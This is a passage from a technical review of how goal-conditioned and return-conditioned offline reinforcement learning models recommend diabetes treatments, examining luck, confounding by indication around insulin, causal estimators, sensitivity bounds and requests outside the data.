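Russo illustrates the trade-off with 100 options that past practice chose equally often. Ninety-nine are erratic, with an average payoff of 0.5 and most payoffs close to 0 or 1. The other is consistent, with an average of 0.9. As the threshold for success rises, the average payoff at first improves much more than with the faithful label, but at very high thresholds it falls below the average under past practice.

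The good option gives an outcome above 0.8 in 92% of cases, compared with 30% for a typical erratic option. But it gives an outcome above 0.99 in only 1.5% of cases, compared with 6% for the erratic one. The two are equally likely to exceed a threshold of about 0.97. A user who sees only the model's recommendations can't tell whether a requested outcome is above or below that threshold.

### Later tests with random outcomes

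This problem does not show up in many standard tests, because in them the same action nearly always has the same result. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) includes a maze designed to expose it. A simulated robot that enters a black hole in the maze comes out at one of three exits, chosen at random, one of which is a dead end. The log includes lucky trips that make the black holes look like shortcuts.

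Goal-conditioned cloning reached the goal in only 25% to 31% of attempts when trained on two kinds of log from this maze. These low rates are not strong evidence that luck did harm. With logs of long journeys, cloning did about as badly in a maze of the same size without black holes (24% and 29% for two robots) as in this one (26% and 25%). With logs of short journeys, it did better with the black holes than without them, probably because a random jump sometimes took the robot where it needed to go.

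Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, ran a better-controlled experiment in which they varied the number of black holes from none to four and collected each log in the same way. With logs of long journeys, HIQL, an existing method, had a high success rate without black holes, but the rate fell substantially as they added more. HIQL relies on value estimates, so the experiment does not directly measure the effect on goal-conditioned cloning.

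Their own planner identifies places where the future is hard to predict and considers everywhere the robot could end up after passing through them. It avoids a route if any of those end points would cut the robot off from the goal. In the mazes with black holes, it succeeded in 90% to 99% of attempts, while none of the earlier methods they tested exceeded 53%. When they kept the planner but judged routes in the older way, its success fell from 91% to 44%. Medicine would need a less strict rule, because every drug fails some patients, and a program that rejected any drug with a possible bad outcome could not recommend anything.

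Chance does not always do much harm to return-conditioned models. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a shop that sets prices for perishable stock while demand varies at random. Two such models earned 97.0% and 96.3% of the best possible average return, compared with 96.8% for cloning. The logged prices were already good, and the requested return was close to what the best policy earns on average, so the models did not have to imitate extremely lucky sales.

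When Rawat made the logged prices almost random, the return-conditioned models fell to 86%, while cloning stayed at 95% or more. He attributes the fall to a lack of good examples. Luck could also explain it, because a high return in such a log is more likely to reflect lucky demand. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### Chance in HbA1c results

A patient's HbA1c can differ between tests because of laboratory error, a recent illness or a few weeks of unusual eating. If this variation is the same on every drug, it mostly weakens the target's effect on the recommendation. In the clinic, adding random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3 points to the results on both drugs reduces the steady drug's share from 73% to 66% for a requested HbA1c below 7.0%. The recommendation moves towards past practice because the result is weaker evidence about the drug.

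Because of random variation, patients with extreme results also tend to have less extreme ones at their next test, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose patients on a drug average 7.5%, and half of the variance in their results comes from lasting differences between patients and half from changes between tests. Patients with a result of 6.5% will then average 7.0% at their next test on the same drug. Relabelling records these patients as examples of how to reach 6.5%, although many will not stay there.

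The same effect occurs before a prescription. Patients with an unusually high result tend to have a lower one next time even if the doctor changes nothing. Among patients with the same recorded state, this raises the success rate of every drug, including the current one, so it does not by itself favour a new drug. But comparing each patient's results before and after a change of drug would give the new drug too much credit.

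Lee and colleagues label each stretch of history with the lowest later HbA1c, which makes their diabetes model more vulnerable to chance. Suppose each patient in the two-drug clinic stays on one drug for four tests, and the results vary independently. The lowest of the four results is on average 6.80% on the steady drug and 6.47% on the variable drug. Ranking the drugs by these labels puts them in the wrong order, and half of the patients on the variable drug have a label below 6.5%, although their results average 7.5%.

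Patients in the Korean log had many chances to reach a target by luck. Although many tests are missing, there are about eight later results to choose from for an average patient's early prescriptions. If a patient's HbA1c stayed around 7.5% and varied with a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest of eight results would average about 7.1%. Insulin's effect could also look variable in this log, because a single entry covers every dose.

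However, the experiment shows no sign that extreme requests backfired. Asking for a normal HbA1c lowered the estimate about as much as the milder request did, whereas a shift towards drugs with worse averages should have raised it. But the program searched each range for its most confident recommendation, so it may have avoided the most extreme targets.

### Repeated tests and wider ranges

A developer can reduce the role of chance by requiring several good results instead of one. If test results vary independently, 50% of patients on the steady drug and 0.9% of those on the variable drug have all four results below 7.0%. Requiring all four raises the steady drug's share of qualifying patients from 73% to 98%.

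This works only for variation between a patient's tests. If the variable drug suits some patients and not others, each patient's four results will be similar and the share will stay close to 73%. Repeated tests also don't help when the target is out of reach. Only about 0.1% of patients on the variable drug would average below 6.0% over four tests, but far fewer would on the steady one, so the model would still choose the variable drug. The stricter definition also needs more complete records. If HbA1c results were missing independently at the Korean rate, only about 15% of courses with four admissions would have all four.

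Target ranges like those Vélez García and colleagues propose give the model more examples than exact values do, and make small measurement errors matter less. But an open-ended range also includes extreme results reached by luck. In the two-drug clinic, the steady drug's share is 89% when the request is for exactly 6.8%, but only 40% when it is for "below 6.8%". A range with a lower limit works better than an open-ended one, and "between 6.5% and 7.0%" gives the steady drug a share of 85%. For HbA1c, a lower limit also makes medical sense because pushing blood sugar too low is dangerous.

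### Diet and adherence missing from the record

Some of what looks like chance has a cause that nobody recorded. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a set of Atari games with different kinds of added randomness, distinguish random events from missing information about the state. If o is what the record shows, s is the patient's full state and s′ is the next result, the variance splits into two parts:

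Var(s′|o,a) = E[Var(s′|s,a)] + Var(E[s′|s,a])

The first part would remain even with a perfect record. The second comes from differences between patients whose records look the same, such as whether they take their tablets or have changed their diet.

Suppose half of the patients on the variable drug take it reliably and average 6.7%, while the other half often skip it and average 8.3%. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.6, the overall average is still 7.5% and the overall standard deviation is still 1.0. The missing information about adherence accounts for 64% of the variance. Reliable patients do better on average with this drug than with the steady one, which averages 6.9%, so a recommender with adherence data could offer them the variable drug and offer the others the steady one.

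Testing a recommender against a forecasting model may not reveal this variation. Barsainyan and colleagues found that two forecasting models greatly underestimated how much outcomes varied. The gap between real and predicted variance was about 1.3 in the ordinary games and more than 300 after they added random events. They did not test goal conditioning, but several of the sepsis results depend on forecasting models. A forecaster that predicts too little variation would make a requested outcome look easier to control than it is.

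## Confounding: when the reason for a prescription also affects the outcome

An unrecorded cause such as adherence makes a patient's next result harder to predict. If the doctor knows about the cause and prescribes accordingly, the cause also biases the success rates in the log. Statisticians call this confounding by indication. Insulin's success rate is especially prone to this bias because doctors often reserve insulin for patients whose blood sugar other drugs no longer control.

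### A clinic that does not record severity

Suppose a clinic treats 100 patients with mild diabetes and 100 with severe diabetes. The doctors can tell which cases are severe, but the log doesn't record severity, so all 200 patients have the same recorded state s. The numbers are again invented.

| Patients | Treatment | Number treated | Number who reach the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
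| Mild | Insulin | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Mild | No insulin | 90 | 63 | 70% |
| Severe | Insulin | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Severe | No insulin | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| All | Insulin | 90 | 41 | 46% |
| All | No insulin | 110 | 65 | 59% |

Insulin raises the success rate by 20 percentage points for mild patients and by 30 for severe ones. But a developer who has only the log sees just the last two rows, where insulin appears to lower success from 59% to 46%. The comparison reverses because eight in nine patients on insulin have severe diabetes, which is hard to control with any treatment.

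Of the 106 patients who reached the target, 41 were on insulin. Asking for the target therefore lowers insulin's share from 45% to 39%.

| Policy | Mild patients on insulin | Severe patients on insulin | Patients who reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10% | 80% | 53% |
| Clone | 45% | 45% | 51% |
| Goal-conditioned model | 39% | 39% | 50% |
| Goal-conditioned model, if the log included severity | 13% | 94% | 55% |
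| Insulin for everyone | 100% | 100% | 65% |

The clone does worse than the doctors because severity is not among its inputs. It prescribes as much insulin overall as they do, but regardless of severity, although severe patients benefit more. The goal-conditioned model also lacks this input, and conditioning on the outcome shifts its prescriptions further in the wrong direction. If either model showed only its most likely suggestion, nobody would receive insulin and the success rate would fall to 40%.

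Confounding can also make a drug look better than it is. If doctors avoid giving frail patients a drug with unpleasant side effects, the drug's users will be healthier than average, and a goal-conditioned model will recommend it too often.

### Observed and interventional probabilities

The success rates in the log, P(g|s,a), are observed probabilities, which describe only the patients whom doctors chose for each drug. A recommender needs the interventional probability, P(g|s,do(a)), which is how often the target would follow if patients in state s received the drug regardless of the doctor's reasons. If u stands for the unrecorded cause, here severity, then

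P(g|s,a) = Σᵤ P(u|s,a) × P(g|s,a,u)

P(g|s,do(a)) = Σᵤ P(u|s) × P(g|s,a,u)

The formulas differ only in how they weight the mild and severe groups. The observed probability with insulin uses each group's share of the patients who received it, 11% mild and 89% severe, so it is 0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.4 = 0.46. The interventional probability uses each group's share of the whole clinic, half mild and half severe, so it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Without insulin, the observed probability is 0.59 and the interventional probability is 0.40.

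*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) shows that the two probabilities are equal if the learner has the same information as whoever made the logged decisions. A program that learns from its own prescriptions meets this condition, because it has access to everything that influenced its choices. A program that learns from doctors' records often lacks some of the information the doctors used.

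Suppose the clinic gave insulin to a random 39% of its patients, as the goal-conditioned model recommends. The new log would contain the correct rates of 65% and 40%, and a model trained on it would recommend insulin more often. Repeated rounds could correct the error, but only after the first round had harmed some patients. The correction would fail if doctors overrode the program mainly for severe patients, because severity would then influence the prescriptions again.

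### Why the improvement guarantee fails

Russo's guarantee holds only if past prescriptions depended on nothing but the recorded state, but in this clinic they also depended on severity, which was not recorded. Based on the observed success rates, the new policy should raise the share of patients who reach the target from 53% to 54%, but it will lower it to 50%.

Comparing the model with a clone would not reveal the error, because insulin's share changes by only six percentage points and a developer would read that as a sign of a small gain.

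Methods that give the success rates more weight do more harm. Raising the rates to the power w = 3, as Frans and colleagues propose, lowers insulin's share to 27% and success to 47%. If the recommender chooses the treatment with the highest success rate in the log, no one gets insulin, and success falls to 40%.

### Insulin in real records

Violante-Ortiz, Narvaez Gallifa and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Type of Antidiabetic Treatment and Glycemic Control*, studied 995 patients at a specialist centre in Mexico. HbA1c was 7% or lower for 22.1% of the 780 patients on tablets alone and 9.3% of the 215 who also took insulin. If a goal-conditioned model learned from these figures alone and was asked for an HbA1c of 7% or lower, it would recommend insulin for 10% of patients, compared with the 22% who took it in the study.

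The patients on insulin had had diabetes for 16 years on average, compared with 8 years for the others. The odds of reaching the target were 2.76 times as high on tablets alone, and still 2.35 times as high after adjusting for diabetes duration, age, sex and body mass index. Violante-Ortiz and colleagues attribute the difference to more advanced disease, not to any failing of insulin. They had no data on adherence, insulin doses or kidney function.

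In randomised trials, by contrast, patients who added insulin were more likely to get their HbA1c below 7%. In a trial described by American Health & Drug Benefits, researchers randomly assigned 515 people already taking metformin to add either insulin or sitagliptin, a tablet. Both groups started with an average HbA1c of 8.5%, and after 24 weeks 68% of the insulin group and 42% of the sitagliptin group were below 7%, according to MDedge. The systematic review *Free Versus Fixed-Ratio Combination of Basal Insulin and GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* reports that, among patients whose blood sugar stayed high on a GLP-1 drug, those who added insulin were 2.2 times as likely to get below 7% as those who continued unchanged.

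The trials don't show how well insulin would work for the patients in Mexico, who may have had more advanced disease. In the sitagliptin trial, the insulin group could also adjust their dose while the other group could not. Still, if insulin helps and doctors give it mainly to the hardest cases, records and trials should differ in this way.

Some confounders, such as a patient's starting HbA1c, are recorded in the log. *Evaluation of effectiveness of treatment paradigm for newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2019) followed 5,770 patients in China for a year. Of those on one type of tablet, 74.3% reached an HbA1c below 7%, compared with 45.0% of those on insulin and at least three types of tablet. But the insulin group started at 10.5% and the tablet group at 7.4%. HbA1c fell more in the insulin group, by 3.1 percentage points compared with 1.1, though that group had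 only about 20 patients and regression to the mean probably explains part of its larger fall.

A goal-conditioned model that takes the starting HbA1c as an input can compare patients who began at the same level, but that may not be enough to remove the confounding. After Cai and colleagues adjusted for blood sugar and other characteristics, patients on insulin alone were still 7% less likely to reach the target than patients on no drug.

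The same problem affects more serious outcomes. *Mortality and other important diabetes-related outcomes with insulin vs other antihyperglycemic therapies* (Currie, Poole and colleagues, 2013) examined British records of 84,622 patients and found that the death rate on insulin alone was 2.2 times the rate on metformin alone, even after adjustment. *Basal insulin and cardiovascular and other outcomes in dysglycemia* (Gerstein, Bosch and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial that randomly assigned 12,537 people to insulin or standard care. Over about six years, the rates of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death were almost the same in both groups (a ratio of 1.02). *Cancer Incidence and Mortality in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that the trial also found no effect on overall mortality. The contrast suggests that confounding inflated the British figure, but it can't show by how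 much, because some trial participants did not yet have diabetes and the trial compared insulin with standard care, not metformin.

### Three assumptions behind a causal estimate

To estimate an interventional probability from a log, researchers usually rely on three assumptions, which Ma, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2025), in *DeepBlip*, state for treatments that continue over time:

- Consistency means that the recorded result is the one the patient would have if assigned the treatment they in fact received. The treatment's name must therefore mean the same thing for everyone. The Korean diabetes log strains this assumption because one entry for insulin covers every dose.
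- Sequential ignorability means that, among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice at each step is unrelated to how they would respond to each treatment.
- Positivity, or overlap, means that patients with any given history had some chance of receiving each treatment.

The invented clinic violates only sequential ignorability, and no analysis of its log could reveal this. The same log could come from a clinic where all patients are alike, the doctors prescribe at random, and insulin itself lowers success from 59% to 46%. The right advice would then be to avoid insulin. To tell these clinics apart, a developer needs information from outside the log, such as a trial or the doctors' account of their reasons. According to *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers generally assume no confounding.

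### Confounding that changes over time

When treatment continues for months, an earlier drug can change the measurements that doctors use to choose the next one. Suppose that June HbA1c is high for 20% of patients who added a drug in March and for 60% of those who did not. If nobody changes treatment in June, 80% of patients with a low June result reach the target in September, as do 20% of those with a high one. The March drug then raises the share of patients who reach the target from 44% to 68%.

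A developer who compares only patients with the same June result will find no benefit from the March drug, because its whole effect came through that result. Ignoring the June result causes a different problem, because doctors use it to choose the June prescription and give more treatment to patients who were already doing badly. Ma and colleagues call this time-varying confounding, and ordinary adjustment can't correct for it.

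Hindsight relabelling avoids the first mistake because it predicts the March prescription from what was known in March and from the September result. But the September result also depends on what the doctors did in June. Suppose they add a drug for everyone with a high June result, which raises those patients' success rate from 20% to 50%. The success rate in the log will then be 74% with the March drug and 62% without it, a gap of 12 points instead of 24. The smaller gap correctly estimates the March drug's benefit when usual care follows, but it would be too low for a patient who is unlikely to come back in June.

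### Balanced representations and newer estimators

Lee and colleagues scored their diabetes recommendations with a model that summarises each patient's history. The summary is meant to contain no information about which treatment the doctor chose, so that patients on different treatments have similar, or balanced, summaries, somewhat as they would in a randomised trial.

Their model came from the Counterfactual Recurrent Network (2020), in which one part predicts the outcome from the summary and another predicts the treatment. A gradient reversal layer flips the training signal from the treatment predictor, so training changes the summary to make the treatment harder to predict. The Causal Transformer (2022) has a similar aim but uses three connected subnetworks and a domain confusion loss, which is lowest when the treatment predictor can do no better than assign equal probabilities.

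Ma and colleagues object that balancing was designed to reduce random error in small samples, not to remove confounding, and that it can introduce bias. This could happen in the invented clinic if its log included severity. Because severity predicts insulin, a perfectly balanced summary would have to leave it out, and the estimates would return to 46% and 59%. Real networks balance only partly, since they also have to predict the outcome, but they aren't guaranteed to keep the information needed for a correct estimate.

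Older statistical methods have firmer foundations, and researchers have built neural networks on three of them:

- G-computation predicts the result of a treatment for each kind of patient and averages over all patients. If the clinic recorded severity, this would give (90% + 40%)/2 = 65% for insulin.
- Marginal structural models give each patient a weight of one divided by the probability of the treatment they received. The 9 mild patients who succeeded on insulin would count 10 times each and the 32 severe ones 1.25 times each. That makes 130 successes out of 200, or 65% again. Over many decisions the probabilities multiply, so a few patients can end up with enormous weights.
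- Structural nested mean models estimate how much each treatment adds at each step, which statisticians call a blip. In the clinic, insulin's blip is 20 points for mild patients and 30 for severe ones.

DeepBlip is a neural version of the third method. It first predicts each treatment and outcome from the patient's history, then estimates the blips from the differences between those predictions and what happened. Earlier versions estimated the blips one step at a time, working backwards, but DeepBlip estimates them all together.

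In *Target-Driven Policy Optimization for Sequential Counterfactual Outcome Control*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply causal assumptions to a system that takes a target as input and combines hindsight relabelling with estimates of long-term value. On simulated data based on MIMIC-III, outcomes after six steps were typically 0.39 away from the target, compared with 0.65 for the best earlier method.

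Both systems still assume sequential ignorability, so they can correct for a confounder only if the log records it. In the original clinic, where nobody recorded severity, G-computation and weighting would both give 46% with insulin and 59% without it.

### Can a detailed history stand in for what is missing?

A supporter of goal conditioning might reply that severity shows up in the patient's record. A patient with severe diabetes will probably have a history of high HbA1c results, several drugs and frequent appointments. A transformer can take all of this as input, and with enough of it, the doctor's unrecorded judgement may add little information.

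Experiments give this reply some support. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes three simulated tasks in which a hidden cause affected both the logged actions and the rewards. A program that adjusted for recorded signals of the hidden cause kept earning high rewards as the confounding grew stronger, while a standard program did worse.

How well this works depends on how good the signals are. Suppose the clinic's log includes a blood marker that correctly classifies 90% of patients as mild or severe. Among patients with a high marker, insulin now looks better than no insulin (41% reach the target with it and 30% without). Among those with a low marker, it still looks slightly worse (66% and 69%). With the goal-conditioned model, 53% of patients would reach the target, as many as with the doctors and slightly more than with a clone that uses the same marker (52%).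 If the marker were right for only 70% of patients, insulin would look worse in both groups.

Some causes of a decision are never recorded in the logs. Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs on logs from a simulated maze with a short route through three patches of swamp. At every step, each patch had a 30% chance of trapping anyone who entered it. The demonstrator who produced the logs could see which patches were dangerous and waited when necessary, so the short route looked safe in the logs. Goal-conditioned cloning never took the safe detour and reached the goal in only 34.7% of attempts, about the chance of crossing all three patches blindly (0.7³ = 34.3%).

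The program had a history of four recent positions, but this couldn't help because the danger changed at random. The medical equivalent would be something a patient first mentions at the appointment, such as having just stopped taking their tablets. Because the demonstrations reached the goal, conditioning on it could add little to ordinary cloning, so this experiment mainly shows the harm of missing information.

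In the heart failure trial RALES, spironolactone reduced deaths by 30%, according to *Initiation of eplerenone vs. spironolactone and all-cause mortality in HFrEF*. *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* describes an attempt to reproduce this result from patient records by comparing closely matched users and non-users of the drug. The users appeared substantially more likely to die, probably because of confounding by indication. A transformer may use more of each patient's history than such matching does, but as the history becomes more detailed, there are fewer comparable patients who received different treatments.

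### Sensitivity analysis

If a developer can't rule out an unrecorded cause, they can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the recommendation. One method sets a limit on how much the cause could raise or lower a patient's odds of receiving a drug. In the invented clinic, 90 patients received insulin and 110 did not, so the average odds are 0.82. A limit of 2 means that every patient's true odds are between half and twice that figure. For each limit, the developer can calculate the lowest and highest success rates compatible with the log.

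| Largest factor by which the hidden cause changes the odds | Success if everyone received insulin | Success if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden cause) | 46% | 59% |
| 1.33 | 39% to 53% | 53% to 64% |
| 2 | 33% to 61% | 46% to 68% |
| 7.4 | 24% to 71% | 36% to 75% |
| No limit | 20.5% to 75.5% | 32.5% to 77.5% |

The ranges meet at a factor of about 1.33, and beyond that insulin could be the better treatment. Severity changes the odds much more in this clinic, lowering them by a factor of 7.4 for mild patients and raising them by a factor of 4.9 for severe patients. The developer wouldn't know these figures but could calculate how much a recorded cause, such as the duration of diabetes, changes the odds. If that factor is 2, it would be rash to assume that every unrecorded cause changes the odds by a factor of less than 1.33.

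The bottom row gives the Manski bounds, which require no assumption about the hidden cause. Of the 200 patients, 41 succeeded on insulin, and the 110 who never received it might all have failed or all have succeeded with it. The success rate if all 200 had received insulin is therefore between 41/200 and 151/200. Bounds this wide rarely show which of two drugs is better.

Huang and colleagues use the same idea to train a cautious program. Where the demonstrator might have acted differently, the program assumes a bad outcome, within limits on how abruptly outcomes can change between similar actions. In the swamp maze, it took the detour and reached the goal every time. In a harder maze with falling rocks, it succeeded in 81.5% of attempts, compared with 49.8% for goal-conditioned cloning, although its training there included collisions from forced crossings.

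The treatment with the better worst case is not always the better treatment. In the clinic, the worst-case success rate is 20.5% with insulin and 32.5% without, so a program that compared worst cases would withhold insulin from everyone. The worst-case calculation counts every patient who did not receive a treatment as a failure for that treatment, which puts treatments that doctors use less often at a disadvantage.

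## Targets, patients and drug combinations missing from the records

Confounding distorts the results in a log, but for some requests the log has no results at all, because no similar patient reached the target or received the drug. The support of a log is the set of state, action and target combinations that occur often enough to learn from. A model has to extrapolate for any combination outside that set. Extrapolation can happen in four ways.

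| What the log lacks | Example | Exact formula | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who reached the target | A request for an HbA1c of 4.1% | 0/0, undefined | A probability for every drug set |
| Similar patients who reached it | 5.5%, which only newly diagnosed patients reached, for someone who has had diabetes for 20 years | 0/0 for this patient | An answer based on the other patients |
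| The drug set | Three drugs that doctors never combined | Zero | A small or large probability, unless the developer removes that option |
| The patient's new state | An HbA1c of 6.2% on five drugs, after following the model's advice | Undefined, because nobody was in that state | An answer based on states that look similar |

All goal conditioning is based on the formula π(a|s,g) = μ(a|s) × P(g|s,a) / P(g|s). If doctors never used a drug in state s, μ(a|s) is zero, so the goal-conditioned policy also gives that drug zero probability. If nobody in that state reached the target, P(g|s,a) and P(g|s) are both zero and the formula is undefined.

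A network always produces a recommendation, because its last step turns the scores for the drug sets into probabilities that add up to 1. The training loss includes only cases in the log, so it doesn't determine the recommendation for any others. Suppose two networks both give insulin a probability of 50% for a target of 8% and 73% for a target of 7%, matching the log. There are no data below 7%. For a target of 5%, the first network continues the trend and gives insulin 95%, while the second stays at 73%. Their training losses are identical, so the log gives no reason to prefer either.

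### How thin the diabetes log is

Lee and colleagues' diabetes model can recommend only the 441 drug sets, out of 4,096 possible, that occur in the Korean log. This restriction matches the exact formula for sets that nobody received. It doesn't exclude sets that some patients received but patients similar to the current one did not, such as a set that includes metformin for someone with very poor kidney function. The network still gives those sets some probability, and only training examples from similar patients can keep that probability low.

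The targets are sparser. The log has 9,406 sequences, so a target that occurs once in a thousand sequences has about nine examples, seven or eight of them in the training data. These patients will differ in age, kidney function and previous drugs. There are also 61,740 possible pairs of a target and a drug set, more than six for every sequence, before we take the patient's state into account.

The request for a normal HbA1c covered 17 targets, from 4.0% to 5.6%, and the program used whichever gave a drug set the highest probability, whether or not similar patients had reached it. That probability can be high even when the model has few examples to rely on, as could happen if the network memorised the prescriptions of a single patient who reached 4.3%. Each target is a separate category, so if no patient reached 4.3%, the numbers that represent this target inside the network would never have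 been trained on a patient's record.

### Requests beyond the best results in the log

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) tested extreme requests on simulated robots, where they could measure the results. They trained models on standard logs of robots learning to run or hop. The achieved return rose with the requested return until it was near the best in the log. When they requested more than that, a plain network's performance often collapsed. On a scale where random actions score about 0 and an expert scores 100, a plain network trained on one log of mostly poor attempts scored −0.4 when asked for an expert's return. A Decision Transformer with the same log and request scored 34.5.

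They suspected that the transformer did better because it could ignore the target. It receives the target and the state as separate inputs, and can learn to give either little weight. When they merged the two inputs to test this, the transformer's performance depended strongly on the requested target and fell quickly when that target was out of range.

Lee and colleagues' diabetes model also receives the target as a separate input, so it may be able to ignore an unfamiliar target. That would be safer than a collapse, but the user would not know that the target had no effect.

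Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, made three fixed requests of a plain network. On their scale, 0 is the return of random actions and 1 is the return of an expert, so 1.1 asks for slightly more than an expert achieves. These are four of their nine logs:

| Log | Score when asked for 0.7 | Asked for 0.9 | Asked for 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
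| Running robot, mediocre attempts | 43 | 37 | 25 |
| Hopping robot, mediocre attempts | 52 | 48 | 38 |
| Hopping robot, half expert attempts | 65 | 96 | 107 |
| Walking robot, half expert attempts | 65 | 69 | 106 |

The same request improved results when the log included expert attempts and worsened them when it did not. A hospital's log is unlikely to include many patients whose treatment was close to perfect, so the first two rows are probably the better guide.

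Pei and colleagues deleted the best attempts from two logs to create gaps. Where few attempts remained, the Decision Transformer's results often strayed from the request. Their own system, which checks possible actions against value estimates, stayed closest to the request.

### Targets that only other patients reached

A target can be common in the log but unreachable for a particular patient. Pei and colleagues call a target feasible in a given state if some action's expected long-term result equals it or comes arbitrarily close to it. They count only actions whose results we can estimate reliably from the log.

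By this definition, even a moderate target can be infeasible. Suppose patients in some state would average an HbA1c of 8.3% on the current drug, 7.5% with a second drug and 7.1% with insulin. A target of 7.8% is well within this range, but none of these treatments produces it on average. A user who wants 7.8% for a frail patient has to choose between 7.5% and 8.3%, and a model that outputs only a drug doesn't show them that choice.

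Asking a network for a target may have no effect when the records show only others reaching it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a simulated maze in which no logged trip from the test's starting point reached the goal, although trips from elsewhere did. When they asked for success anyway, a plain network copied what most trips from that starting point had done, regardless of the request. This worked at first because those trips passed through places from which others had reached the goal. After the researchers added trips that set off in a different direction, the network followed those and failed.

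In a clinic, the equivalent would be a model that, given an ambitious target, recommends whatever doctors usually prescribe to such patients. The recommendation might be reasonable, but a model trained only to imitate prescriptions would make the same one, so the target displayed next to it would be misleading.

### Drugs that doctors seldom prescribed

The exact formula limits how much probability a new policy can give to rare drugs. Russo finds that if an action has a small probability δ under past practice, a policy within a fixed chi-squared distance of that practice can give it a probability at most proportional to √δ.

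In the invented clinic, the distance limit was 0.49. This would let a drug's share of patients rise from 1% to at most 8%, while a drug given to one patient in 10,000 could reach only 0.7%. The same numerical limit on KL divergence, a more common measure of the distance between policies, would let the rarer drug's share exceed 8%.

This caution weakens as the target becomes rarer. The formula can multiply a drug's share by at most 1/P(g|s), which is about 4 if 23% of patients reach the target and 50 if only 2% do. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients received a drug and all 10 reached a difficult target, as did 10 of the other 990. The model would then recommend that drug half the time, based on 10 patients.

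For a target that nobody reached, nothing limits how far the recommendations can move from past practice. Russo's proof assumes that past practice had some chance of success in every state, and most of his results concern exact conditioning, not a network trained on limited data. His limit depends on dividing by the average success rate, which is impossible when there were no successes. A network asked for such a target can therefore move far from past practice. Under the exact rule, a large change in prescriptions would mean a large improvement, but here it would not indicate any improvement.

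Methods that estimate the value of each action have the same gap. In Rawat's example, a company decides when to replace engines. Replacing them at high mileage is the best choice, but the log includes no case of it. The true value of that choice is 4.3, but one standard method estimated it as 0 and a more pessimistic one as −2.8. Both estimates came from the methods' settings, since the log had no information about that choice.

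### Patients whose treatment has followed the model

A recommender can also create its own unfamiliar cases. If it intensifies treatment earlier than doctors did, some patients will soon be on more drugs, with lower blood sugar, than almost anyone in the log. Its next recommendation for them must then cover a kind of patient that appears rarely or never in the log. If 5% of the patients who have not yet been in such a state enter one at each visit, about a third of all patients will have done so after eight visits.

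Errors can compound from there, because a poor prescription in an unfamiliar state may lead to an even less familiar one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove an upper bound on the harm from an imperfectly trained model. The bound grows with the square of the number of decisions and with the largest ratio of a state's frequency under the new policy to its frequency in the log. If the new policy reaches a state that never occurred in the log, that ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

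In the diabetes model, this can happen because the treatment worked. Each training target is the lowest later HbA1c, so no result after the first admission in a sequence can be below it. Suppose a doctor requests 7.0% and the patient reaches 6.8% at the third admission. If the doctor keeps the same target and enters the full history, the model receives a combination that cannot occur in its training data. The doctor could instead start a new sequence from the latest admission, as the training data do, but then the model would not receive the earlier history.

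Return conditioning has a similar problem because the usual procedure, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lowers the requested total only when points are earned. If the request is for six good HbA1c results out of eight and the first three are bad, the requested total will still be six, with only five tests left.

*Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) measures how far a model's own history departs from its training data. The researchers trained a separate network to predict a simulated robot's next position in a maze, and set a normal range from its errors on unused parts of the log. When a Decision Transformer controlled the robot, the errors stayed above that range for long stretches, increasingly often as the trip went on. The researchers argue that even a well-trained model performs worse on long trips because of the history it receives. A medical history is much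 shorter than a robot's, but each prescription changes it more.

### How common a target has to be

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove how closely return conditioning follows a request when the data are unlimited and the model is perfect. On average, the achieved total falls short of the requested one by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²

- H is the number of decisions, each of which earns between 0 and 1 point.
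- α is the share of logged courses that earned exactly the requested total. If this share varies with the patient's starting state, α is the lowest one.
- ε is the highest probability, for any state and action, that the result differs from the usual one.

The user must also reduce the request as points come in.

Suppose the request is again for six good results out of eight, so H = 8. If 10% of similar patients had exactly six and treatments have their usual result 99.9% of the time, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × (10 + 2) × 64 = 0.77, so patients would average at least 5.2 good results. If only 1% of patients had exactly six, the limit on the shortfall would be 6.5, which exceeds the six requested and so guarantees nothing. The limit would also exceed six if 10% of patients had exactly six but treatments had their usual result only 99% of the time, and no diabetes drug is close to that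 predictable.

This limit is a worst case, and the actual shortfall may be much smaller. But the researchers give examples in which the shortfall comes within a constant factor of the limit, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on α and ε.

If every action has exactly one result, ε and the shortfall are both zero, no matter how rare the target is. But this holds only with unlimited data. Another of their examples shows that with a real log, a rare target can still be out of reach even when results are perfectly predictable.

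In this example, the first decision leads to either a good route or a poor one, and the logged policy chooses each half the time. On the good route, the right action earns 1 point per step, but the logged policy takes it only 10% of the time. On the poor route, the right action earns half a point, and the logged policy takes it 50% of the time. Earning k points therefore takes k right actions on the good route, which has probability 0.1ᵏ, or 2k right actions on the poor route, which has probability 0.5²ᵏ = 0.25ᵏ. For 3 points, these probabilities are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 64. Most of the logged courses that earned 3 points therefore took the poor route, so a model asked for 3 points will nearly always choose it.

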